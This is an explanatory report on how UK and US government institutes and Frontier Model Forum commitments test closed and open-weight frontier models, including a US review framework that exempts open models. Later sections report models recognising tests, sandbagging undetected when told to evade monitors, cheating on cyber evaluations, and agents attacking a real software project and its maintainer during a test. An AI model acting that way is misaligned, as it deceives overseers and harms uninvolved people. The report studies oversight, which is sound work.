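# Safety checks on closed and open-weight frontier AI models: government testing and Frontier Model Forum commitments

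## What are closed and open-weight models, and who checks their safety?

An AI language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts each weight slightly, over and over, until the model produces text well. When someone types a question, software turns the words into numbers, runs them through a long series of calculations with the weights, and turns the result back into words. This software is fairly standard. Developers spend their money on producing the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model.

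Developers of closed models keep the weights on machines they control and only let customers send in requests over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, as Amazon did on 1 December 2026 with Ergo, a model for programming and office work. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). At one byte each, they would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte hard drive. Running Ergo at a useful speed takes far more expensive equipment, but smaller open-weight models need much less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best model able to run on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top of a widely used capability index, while the best able to run on a single server scored ten points below.

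"Open-weight" and "open source" mean different things, although people often use them interchangeably. For a model to be open source, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, also expects the developer to describe the training data. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this condition. Outsiders can download, run and probe such a model, but they usually cannot find out what data it was trained on.

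### What a download allows

Users of a closed model see only its inputs and outputs. The developer can add safeguards against misuse by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, watching for suspicious patterns and banning accounts. It can also change or withdraw the model at any time. A government tester who finds a problem can therefore report it to the developer, which can still fix it for every user.

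Most of these safeguards do not apply to someone who has downloaded the weights. That person can run the model on their own hardware, even offline, so the developer cannot see their requests or ban their account. The download does not include the filters the developer runs on its own service. The model's refusals are trained into the weights, but fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, can weaken or remove them. The developer also cannot recall the model, so existing copies keep working even if it publishes a safer version.

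Businesses want these models because of the same freedoms. Amazon (2026) said it published Ergo because customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Price matters too. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, from July 2026, quotes Mozilla's technology chief as saying that cheaper models can do many routine tasks at up to one-fiftieth of the cost.

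Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of downloading them. The host runs the model and can add its own filters. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can access hundreds of models. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. A host's filters apply only to people using that host, and anyone who dislikes them can switch to another host or download the weights.

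The best-known developers of closed models in late 2026 are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where the developers include Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. In the United States, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta publish weights, as does Thinking Machines, a startup launched by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Mistral does so in France. A company can make both kinds of model. Amazon, for example, had built only closed models before it released the weights of Ergo.

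Closed models still lead open-weight ones, but now by a small margin. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. Whatever a government institute finds in a new closed model may therefore appear in a downloadable one a few months later, which is a large part of why it matters who checks open-weight models.

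### The two institutes and the Forum

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of a team that the British government set up in 2023. When the team's chair arrived that June, the science department (DSIT) employed one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, leading companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed to work with governments on safety testing. By early 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had tested a model before its release. The government changed "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025, in what DSIT called a reset. The institute is part of DSIT and is funded by taxpayers. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than a hundred technical staff. It relies on companies to give it access to unreleased models and has no power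 to block a release. If a result is worrying, it can tell the developer, ministers or the public.

Its American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SSTI, a non-profit that follows US technology policy, reported that the Commerce Department had also adjusted the center's priorities to make it industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), followed an executive order of 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "artificial intelligence"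 with "super intelligence", the president's preferred term. The center's work from before that autumn carries the older name, and the duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* begin much as they did in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

Those duties include evaluating models for dangers to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI does not license models and, like the British institute, cannot stop a release. It also had no statute of its own as of June 2026, when a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to write it into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Without a statute, it depends heavily on whoever is in office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for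 AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives its allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute has. The same report said that CAISI had no permanent director and no longer published its research, and two former officials said that the White House had asked its staff to report there informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that a White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the center more money.

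The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that leading AI companies set up in 2023 under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and chambers of commerce. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives form the board that oversees its director, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. It develops and shares good practice on the most serious risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and says that it does not lobby. A 2024 copy of its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum does not approve or veto models. Each member decides on its own releases, and the safety promises associated with the Forum are ones the companies have made about themselves.

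### Four things that "apply" can mean

People often say that these tests and commitments don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and this is partly true. The institutes' best-known work relies on access that a few large companies grant. The Forum's companies make promises about their own products, and Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek were not members in 2024. The US government's voluntary review of new models, set up under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), reportedly leaves out open models.

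But "apply" is doing a lot of work in that claim. A safety check might apply to a model in any of these senses:

1. A government body asks the developer to hand the model over before release.
2. The developer has promised to assess the model.
3. An institute tests the model anyway, without needing the developer's consent.
4. A law requires the developer to assess the model or submit it for testing.

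The claim could be true in one sense and false in another, and the answer could differ between two open-weight models from different companies.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nothing technical prevents a similar arrangement for a model whose weights the developer intends to publish. The weights are private until publication, so a tester could examine them while the developer can still change the model or hold it back. Whether open-weight models are tested this way therefore depends on which developers the government asks and which of them agree.

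A commitment to the Forum applies only to the company that made it, so a developer outside the Forum breaks no such commitment by releasing a dangerous model, whether open-weight or closed. A member's obligations for an open-weight model depend on the wording of its commitment. The Forum's definition of a frontier model, which it uses for questions of membership, makes no exception for open weights. It covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been widely used for at least twelve months. On Raschka's figures, both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo would qualify, because closed models first reached their scores within the previous six months. Only Ergo comes from a company on the Forum's list.

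In the third sense, the claim is wrong. Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and NIST lists a completed CAISI assessment of it. Britain's AI Security Institute has compared the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with those of closed models. CAISI's duties include evaluating the systems of foreign adversaries, and the leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so testing such models is part of its job. The first results that the British institute published, in May 2024, also came from models that were already public. The weakness of testing a model after release is that anyone who wanted the weights may already have them by the time an institute has a finding to report. And if CAISI has stopped publishing, as the Associated Press reported, outsiders may not learn what it found.

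Unlike all of these, a legal duty can bind a company that has not agreed to it, if the law covers that company. Neither institute's testing began with a legal duty. The UK had passed no new AI legislation when its institute started work, and the American center's agreements are voluntary by their own terms. Legislators can also place duties directly on developers without giving an institute new powers. Whether those duties extend to open-weight models depends on each law's exceptions and its definition of covered models.

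## How do government institutes test a closed model before release?

A government institute needs the developer's consent to test a closed model before release, so the two normally sign an agreement first. The developer supplies one or more versions of the model, and the institute tests them in the days or weeks before launch. The institute then reports to the developer, which decides what to change and when to release. Some of the results become public later.

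### The agreements

MeriTalk, a news site on US government technology, dates the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities. The British institute has made its arrangements one company at a time, and they appear in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of its publications. These are the main ones on both sides:

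| Date | Government | Developer | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | US | Anthropic, OpenAI | Testing and research |
| By September 2025 | UK | Anthropic, OpenAI | Voluntary work on model security |
| December 2025 | UK | Google DeepMind | Research, under a new memorandum |
| May 2026 | US | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Testing before and after release, and research |
| May 2026 | UK | Microsoft | Testing of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on society's resilience |

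In April 2024, the two governments also agreed to test models jointly and share access to them.

According to NIST's announcement, the May 2026 agreements "enable government evaluation of AI models before they are publicly available", as well as assessment after release and other research. Developers supply the models, often with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI runs the tests, and evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, which matters because a realistic test of weapons knowledge can involve secrets. In return, companies learn about weaknesses in their models, which NIST expects to drive "voluntary product improvements".

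The public terms create no firm duty, and either side could let the cooperation lapse. The announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no list of models that a company must submit. It also doesn't require a company to fix what the testers find or to wait for them to finish before release. The signed documents may be more specific.

In its announcements, the British institute similarly described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". Its agreement with Google DeepMind is a memorandum of understanding, which is normally a statement of intent and not an enforceable contract.

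### What the developer hands over

A developer keeps adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so testers work on a near-final version, or on several in turn. They test whether the model's safeguards hold, but they also need versions with the safeguards off to find out what the model could do for someone who got past them. If a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, testers learn little about how much it could help someone make one.

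OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, is a good example because one of its testers published an account with dates. The tester, SecureBio, is a biosecurity non-profit, not a government body, but it worked on the model in the same weeks as the British institute. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes several versions of the same underlying model. Some had the full protections that customers would get. One had only the model's own trained refusals, without the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous biology and block it. Another, which OpenAI has not released, had neither classifiers nor trained refusals.

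Comparing these versions shows which layer of protection blocks a request, and in this case it exposed a fault. An early version without classifiers rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, so one of the two layers, the model's trained refusals, was nearly absent. Ordinary customers might never have noticed, because every version with full protections consistently refused such requests, but in a downloadable model the trained refusals would have been the only layer. After SecureBio reported the fault, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

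The exercise took less than three weeks. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

### What the institutes test, and how long it takes

The British institute described its method in October 2024, in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It was then working on four areas:

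- **Misuse:** how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon.
- **Autonomy:** whether a model could carry out long sequences of actions in ways that limit human oversight.
- **Safeguards:** how well a model's protections stand up to people trying to get round them.
- **Societal impacts:** effects on individuals and society, such as manipulation of people's beliefs.

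It has since added tests of whether models behave as their developers intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for an earlier model in the same family, has sections on two such British evaluations. One tests alignment, or whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended. The other tests monitorability, or how well people can detect misbehaviour by watching the model, including by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers.

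The misuse test that takes the fewest resources is a long list of written questions for the model. Another language model scores the answers using a rubric written by experts, and the institute checks those scores against human ones. Agent tests go further by giving the model tools and a task to complete. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, it must break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. These exercises are easy to score because the model either finds the text or does not.

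Automated tests do not closely resemble how people use a model, and the institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. It also employs specialists to probe models by hand, which is called red teaming. They may take the model through the steps of a particular crime, or give it an open goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. The most demanding method is an uplift study, which compares people using the model with people using only existing tools such as internet search. It comes closest to measuring the extra danger a model creates, but it takes too long to use for every risk.

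With all of these methods, a low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the testers failed to bring it out. To bring out abilities, the institute tries different prompts and settings, trains the model further on relevant tasks, breaks its safeguards and connects it to other software. It keeps the tasks it uses for this tuning separate from those it uses for scoring, because otherwise it could overstate what the model can do. In 2024 it acknowledged that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker might.

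To fit the time available, the institute was piloting three levels of testing:

| Level | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to bring out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, possibly uplift studies | Several weeks |

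A worrying or surprising result at one level of testing triggers the next. The weakness is that if the light tests miss a dangerous ability, testers don't move on to the work that might have found it. The institute listed this problem among its open questions.

### An early joint test: OpenAI's o1

The British and American institutes put their agreement with each other into practice in late 2024, first testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and publishing the results on 19 November. A month later they did the same for OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

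The two governments' institutes tested o1 before its release and published their report afterwards. OpenAI made the full model available on 5 December 2024, and the report appeared on 18 December. Users could not see the findings until then, though OpenAI could have learned of them earlier. This was still more open than before. The AI Security Institute had already run several pre-release tests by October 2024, but its first published results covered only public models.

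### GPT-6.2 Astra and the Zero Energy network

Two years later the British institute was testing whether a model could break into an entire company. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to plan an attack, link many steps together and recover when something fails. In the earlier ranges, staff deliberately left a weak route for the model to find. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, The Last Ones. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated attacks.

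The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. Staff spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this time nobody planted a way in. The accompanying technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the purpose was to see whether a model could find and exploit one on its own.

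The institute gave the task to three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

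The five hours in Constantin's title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

Building the test takes more effort in this kind of testing than running it. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the median price. Building a suitable network for models to attack took five months, and models beat it the first time the institute used it. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that staff had expected the network to last much longer.

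A single government report can include some tests run before a model's release and others run after it. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin, and OpenAI released the model and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The institute published its results on 1 December, two weeks after release. It probably tested GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy after that model went on sale on 3 September, because it started building its harder ranges after April and five months of work would have taken until September at the earliest. By the same reasoning, it probably tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been out since July, after release too.

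#### How much the result proves

Because no route was planted, this is much stronger evidence than the earlier ranges could provide. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for and responding to intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started with a foothold that a real attacker would first have to gain.

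So the test is good evidence that the models can work their way through a well-defended network, but weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside. It cannot show whether human defenders would notice them. In the next version, the institute plans to test the first two abilities separately, with one starting point outside the network and another inside it. It also regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since success on one range does not show the limit of a model's abilities. Failure is harder to interpret, and the institute noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different prompts.

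The results do not describe what an ordinary customer can do with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a version from before deployment, according to Thesis9, which cites *The Guardian*. The company said it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want broader access. This is a fair reply about the public product, but it does not answer the institute's question of how capable the model is without those protections.

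The test also supported OpenAI's earlier judgement. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* rated that model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on OpenAI's scale for dangerous abilities. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at launch. An independent check like this would matter most if a company had rated its own model too low.

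### Where pre-release testing falls short

The British institute finished its Zero Energy runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on a Friday, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. The institute could not have postponed the launch if it had disagreed with OpenAI about how dangerous the model was.

Giving the institutes a veto would be complicated, because a regulator that can block a product needs some standard for approving it, and in 2024 the AI Security Institute considered the science too young for its tests to certify a model as safe. Under the cooperative arrangement, companies also hand over versions with the safeguards removed, which they might resist giving to a body that could use the results against them. SecureBio's experience with GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a developer will sometimes fix a fault within days without being compelled to. But that fault was easy to fix. A finding that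 called for months of delay would be much harder for a developer to accept voluntarily, and none of these examples involved one.

#### Too little time

SecureBio had 18 days between receiving access and submitting its final report. That is enough for the British institute's light or standard level of testing, but probably not for the elevated level, which can take several weeks. Limited time is also a problem for agent tests, because capable models can now work on a single task for a long time. A typical successful GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy lasted almost two days. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median pace would take more than a week if done one after another, so the institute must have run several at once to finish in four days.

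Money and computing power also limit what tests can show. Testers usually cap how much computing power an agent may use, and in mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising the cap changes how capable a model appears. A model that fails a task within the test's budget might succeed for an attacker who spends more.

The institutes keep testing models after release, which CAISI's agreements explicitly allow. GPT-6 Astra shows why this is needed. OpenAI released it on 3 September and reported that it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised tasks. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the public release, the British institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people's programs rely on. Both findings can be true because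 they come from different tests.

#### Findings that stay private

According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models. The public cannot judge most of the findings. The British institute publishes more, but it too chooses what to release and when. Some of its findings appear in developers' own documents, including those from its alignment and monitorability tests of GPT-6 Astra.

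Institutes have good reasons to withhold their testing methods. A detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard is useful to attackers, and the institute says that working out how a model could cause serious harm often requires highly sensitive information. These reasons are weaker grounds for not disclosing which models an institute has tested, for how long, and whether the developer fixed the problems it found. SecureBio published much of this information within about two weeks of GPT-6.2 Astra's release without revealing anything obviously dangerous.

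#### Models that can recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to a model's behaviour if the model acts differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this awareness among the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. The company looked for cases where the model's written reasoning discussed how it would be graded or monitored, and for more serious cases where the model acted on that reasoning in a way that undermined the result. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag (deliberately underperform in tests) without being detected.

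OpenAI replies that these findings come largely from experiments in which it told the model to hide, and that the model broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. That is reassuring about how the model tends to behave, but it doesn't show that testers would notice if a later model began underperforming without being told to. In December 2025, the British institute published a trial of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

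Hiding every sign of a test is difficult. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute placed an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

This problem affects low scores more than high ones. A model cannot break into Zero Energy by pretending to be able to, so a high score on a task like that is harder to fake. But high scores can also mislead, because a model may find a shortcut that the testers did not intend. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read through what a model did as well as count its successes, which takes up more of a short testing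 period.

### The July 2026 incident

Testing can itself put people at risk. In July 2026, during what the AI Security Institute called a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. They submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute gave this account in October 2026, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and said that no harm had resulted.

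The test conditions help explain how this could happen. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, also from October, the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. Some realistic tasks need internet access, but with the safeguards off, that access gave a model with strong hacking skills a way to reach people who had never agreed to take part.

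The institute replayed the scenario to check whether the model had mistaken the real project for part of the exercise. Telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

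The incident weakens the assumption that a government laboratory can safely run a model without its protections. Better containment is a more direct remedy than leaving the safeguards on, which would teach the institutes much less about what a stolen or altered copy could do. On 1 October the institute described security changes it had made to its evaluations and work it still had to do. It kept internet access off throughout its Zero Energy test in November, but the setup error in that test shows that configuration mistakes still happen.

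## What does the US pre-release review cover, and why were open models left out?

Developers can give the US government access to unreleased models through agreements with CAISI. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created another way. The order deals with one danger, AI models that are very good at hacking. It gives the main decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks. The process began when Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

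The government has published the order but not the framework for carrying it out, so almost everything known about the treatment of open models comes from unnamed people. Most of them were describing meetings that the White House held with companies on one day in August.

### The text of the order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to produce a test for identifying dangerous models and a framework for reviewing them. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cyber defence agency, CISA). They had to consult the president's science adviser, the Commerce Department (through NIST) and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House. The order does not mention CAISI by name.

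The test is a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the other agencies. The order's definition does not depend on a model's knowledge of biological or chemical weapons, which CAISI and the British institute also test for.

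The framework is meant to let a developer do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. Work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although summaries often describe them as a review before public release. The government therefore sees the model first, then the partners, then the public. The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no length for the partners' stage, so the whole process could be much shorter than 30 days or longer.

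The partners' stage is meant to give defenders a head start. If a new model can find unknown flaws in banking software, banks could use it to find and fix them before criminals have the same model. Another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. For an open-weight model, the head start lasts only until the developer publishes the weights.

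The order also rules out compulsory approval. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. A writer at Just Security, an online forum on national security law, argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Under a standard closing clause, the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a company that thought officials had mishandled its review would need some other legal ground to sue.

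The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. Its threshold depends on how well a model can hack, and its list of activities that need no licence includes "publication" and "distribution", which describe releasing weights at least as well as launching a paid service. The exemption for open models came two months later, with the framework.

### What companies saw on 4 August

The 60 days ended on 1 August, a date the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also gives. Two days later a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported.

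On Tuesday 4 August, officials went through the framework with staff from leading AI companies. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI attended, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), a report for the conservative news site the Daily Signal. Microsoft also attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Staff from Nvidia, which makes chips and publishes open-weight models, took part too, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

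Axios' *Scoop* gives the most detailed account of the framework's contents. Several people briefed on the meetings said that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. It also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

Other news organisations had their own sources. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, wrote for the *Wall Street Journal*, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, for *Politico*. Their accounts overlap but do not quite match:

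| Account | Sources | Models covered | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Several people briefed on the meetings | Closed-source, state of the art, a national security risk | Excluded |
| Ramkumar | People familiar with the matter | Closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, judged by benchmarks | Exempt if a US company made them |
| Dahlkamp and colleagues | Three people familiar with the policy | Top-tier products from US developers | Exempt |
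| Mitchell | People familiar with the meeting | Advanced frontier models | Exempt for now, with inclusion under consideration |

All four reports agree that the version shown to companies left out American open-weight models. The exemption is therefore fairly well established as of early August, although the reporters were hearing about the same meetings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be. The reports differ on whether the exemption is limited to American models, but this makes little practical difference because the framework is voluntary and nobody expected Chinese developers to take part. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes a person familiar with the discussions, who said that companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that."

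The review probably leaves out many closed models too. Ramkumar's sources expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. Axios also heard that companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out, and that the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. Officials and a developer just behind the leaders could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the developer's model qualifies.

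The reported security terms are stricter than the definitions. During the government's 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version.

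The order is public, and a White House official confirmed that the framework exists. The three-part definition, the exemption, the clause about released models and the security terms all come from people who spoke anonymously, and have not been officially confirmed.

### Why leave open models out?

The White House had not commented on the exclusion of open models when Tech Brew published *The White House sets open weights free* that week, and none of the people who described the meetings gave reporters an official reason. The closest thing to one is National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross's earlier comments about open models in general. Tech Brew quotes him as saying that the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source" and wanted the whole world to prefer it.

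Cairncross had made a similar remark in July, telling reporters that the administration could not achieve the president's vision "without securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem," according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models*. But the remark may have been mainly about ordinary open-source software, which most companies depend on, and only partly about AI models. Cairncross was talking about "open-source scanning and deconfliction", which closely matches the order's plan for a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for software flaws.

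These statements show that the administration wanted more American open models, and a review that could delay their release would work against that goal. But no official has publicly linked this goal to the exemption. Mitchell also reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent advocate of open models, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the framework meetings. The timing suggests Huang could have influenced the exemption, but nobody has reported what they discussed.

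Commentators have offered several explanations of their own:

- **Competition with China.** Tech Brew guessed that the main aim was to encourage American companies to build open models that could compete with cheap Chinese ones.
- **Fear of a closed oligopoly.** Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed more worried about a few closed American companies dominating AI than about Chinese competition.
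- **Futility.** Tech Brew also suggested that a safety review would achieve little if anyone could download the weights and remove the safeguards.

Futility is the least convincing of these explanations for this framework. The order's benchmark measures what a model can do, and a model can hack at least as well without its safeguards. If anything, a government that wanted to warn hospitals and banks about a powerful new hacking tool would have more reason to see it early if everyone was about to get it.

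Exempting open models as a category makes a difference only when one of them is good enough at hacking to qualify for review. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the top American models, but this doesn't explain the exemption, because a weak model would fall below the threshold anyway.

Some critics also thought the exemption would backfire. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost", which was probably not what the administration wanted. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, thought such critics expected too much of the framework, which was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The government has other ways to deal with those models. In 2025 it considered letting American companies host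 Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence.

### The planned extension

The exemption looked temporary from the start. Mitchell's sources said officials told companies at the 4 August meetings that they were considering adding open-weight models. On 12 August, *WIRED* reported that the White House was preparing to do so. *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises that report as saying open models could come under the framework once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

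This would bring the framework closer to the text of the order, which selects models by their abilities rather than by how developers release them. It might not bring in many models, though. If "frontier-level" means equal to the best model of the day, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Ergo would qualify, because both trail the best closed models by months. If it means a fixed level of hacking skill, open models would eventually reach it. The NSA's threshold could be of this second kind, but it is classified, so outsiders can't tell.

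By mid-October, the administration had neither published the framework nor officially confirmed the extension. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know. A day later, Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reported that the administration said it had reached a testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, but had not made it public.

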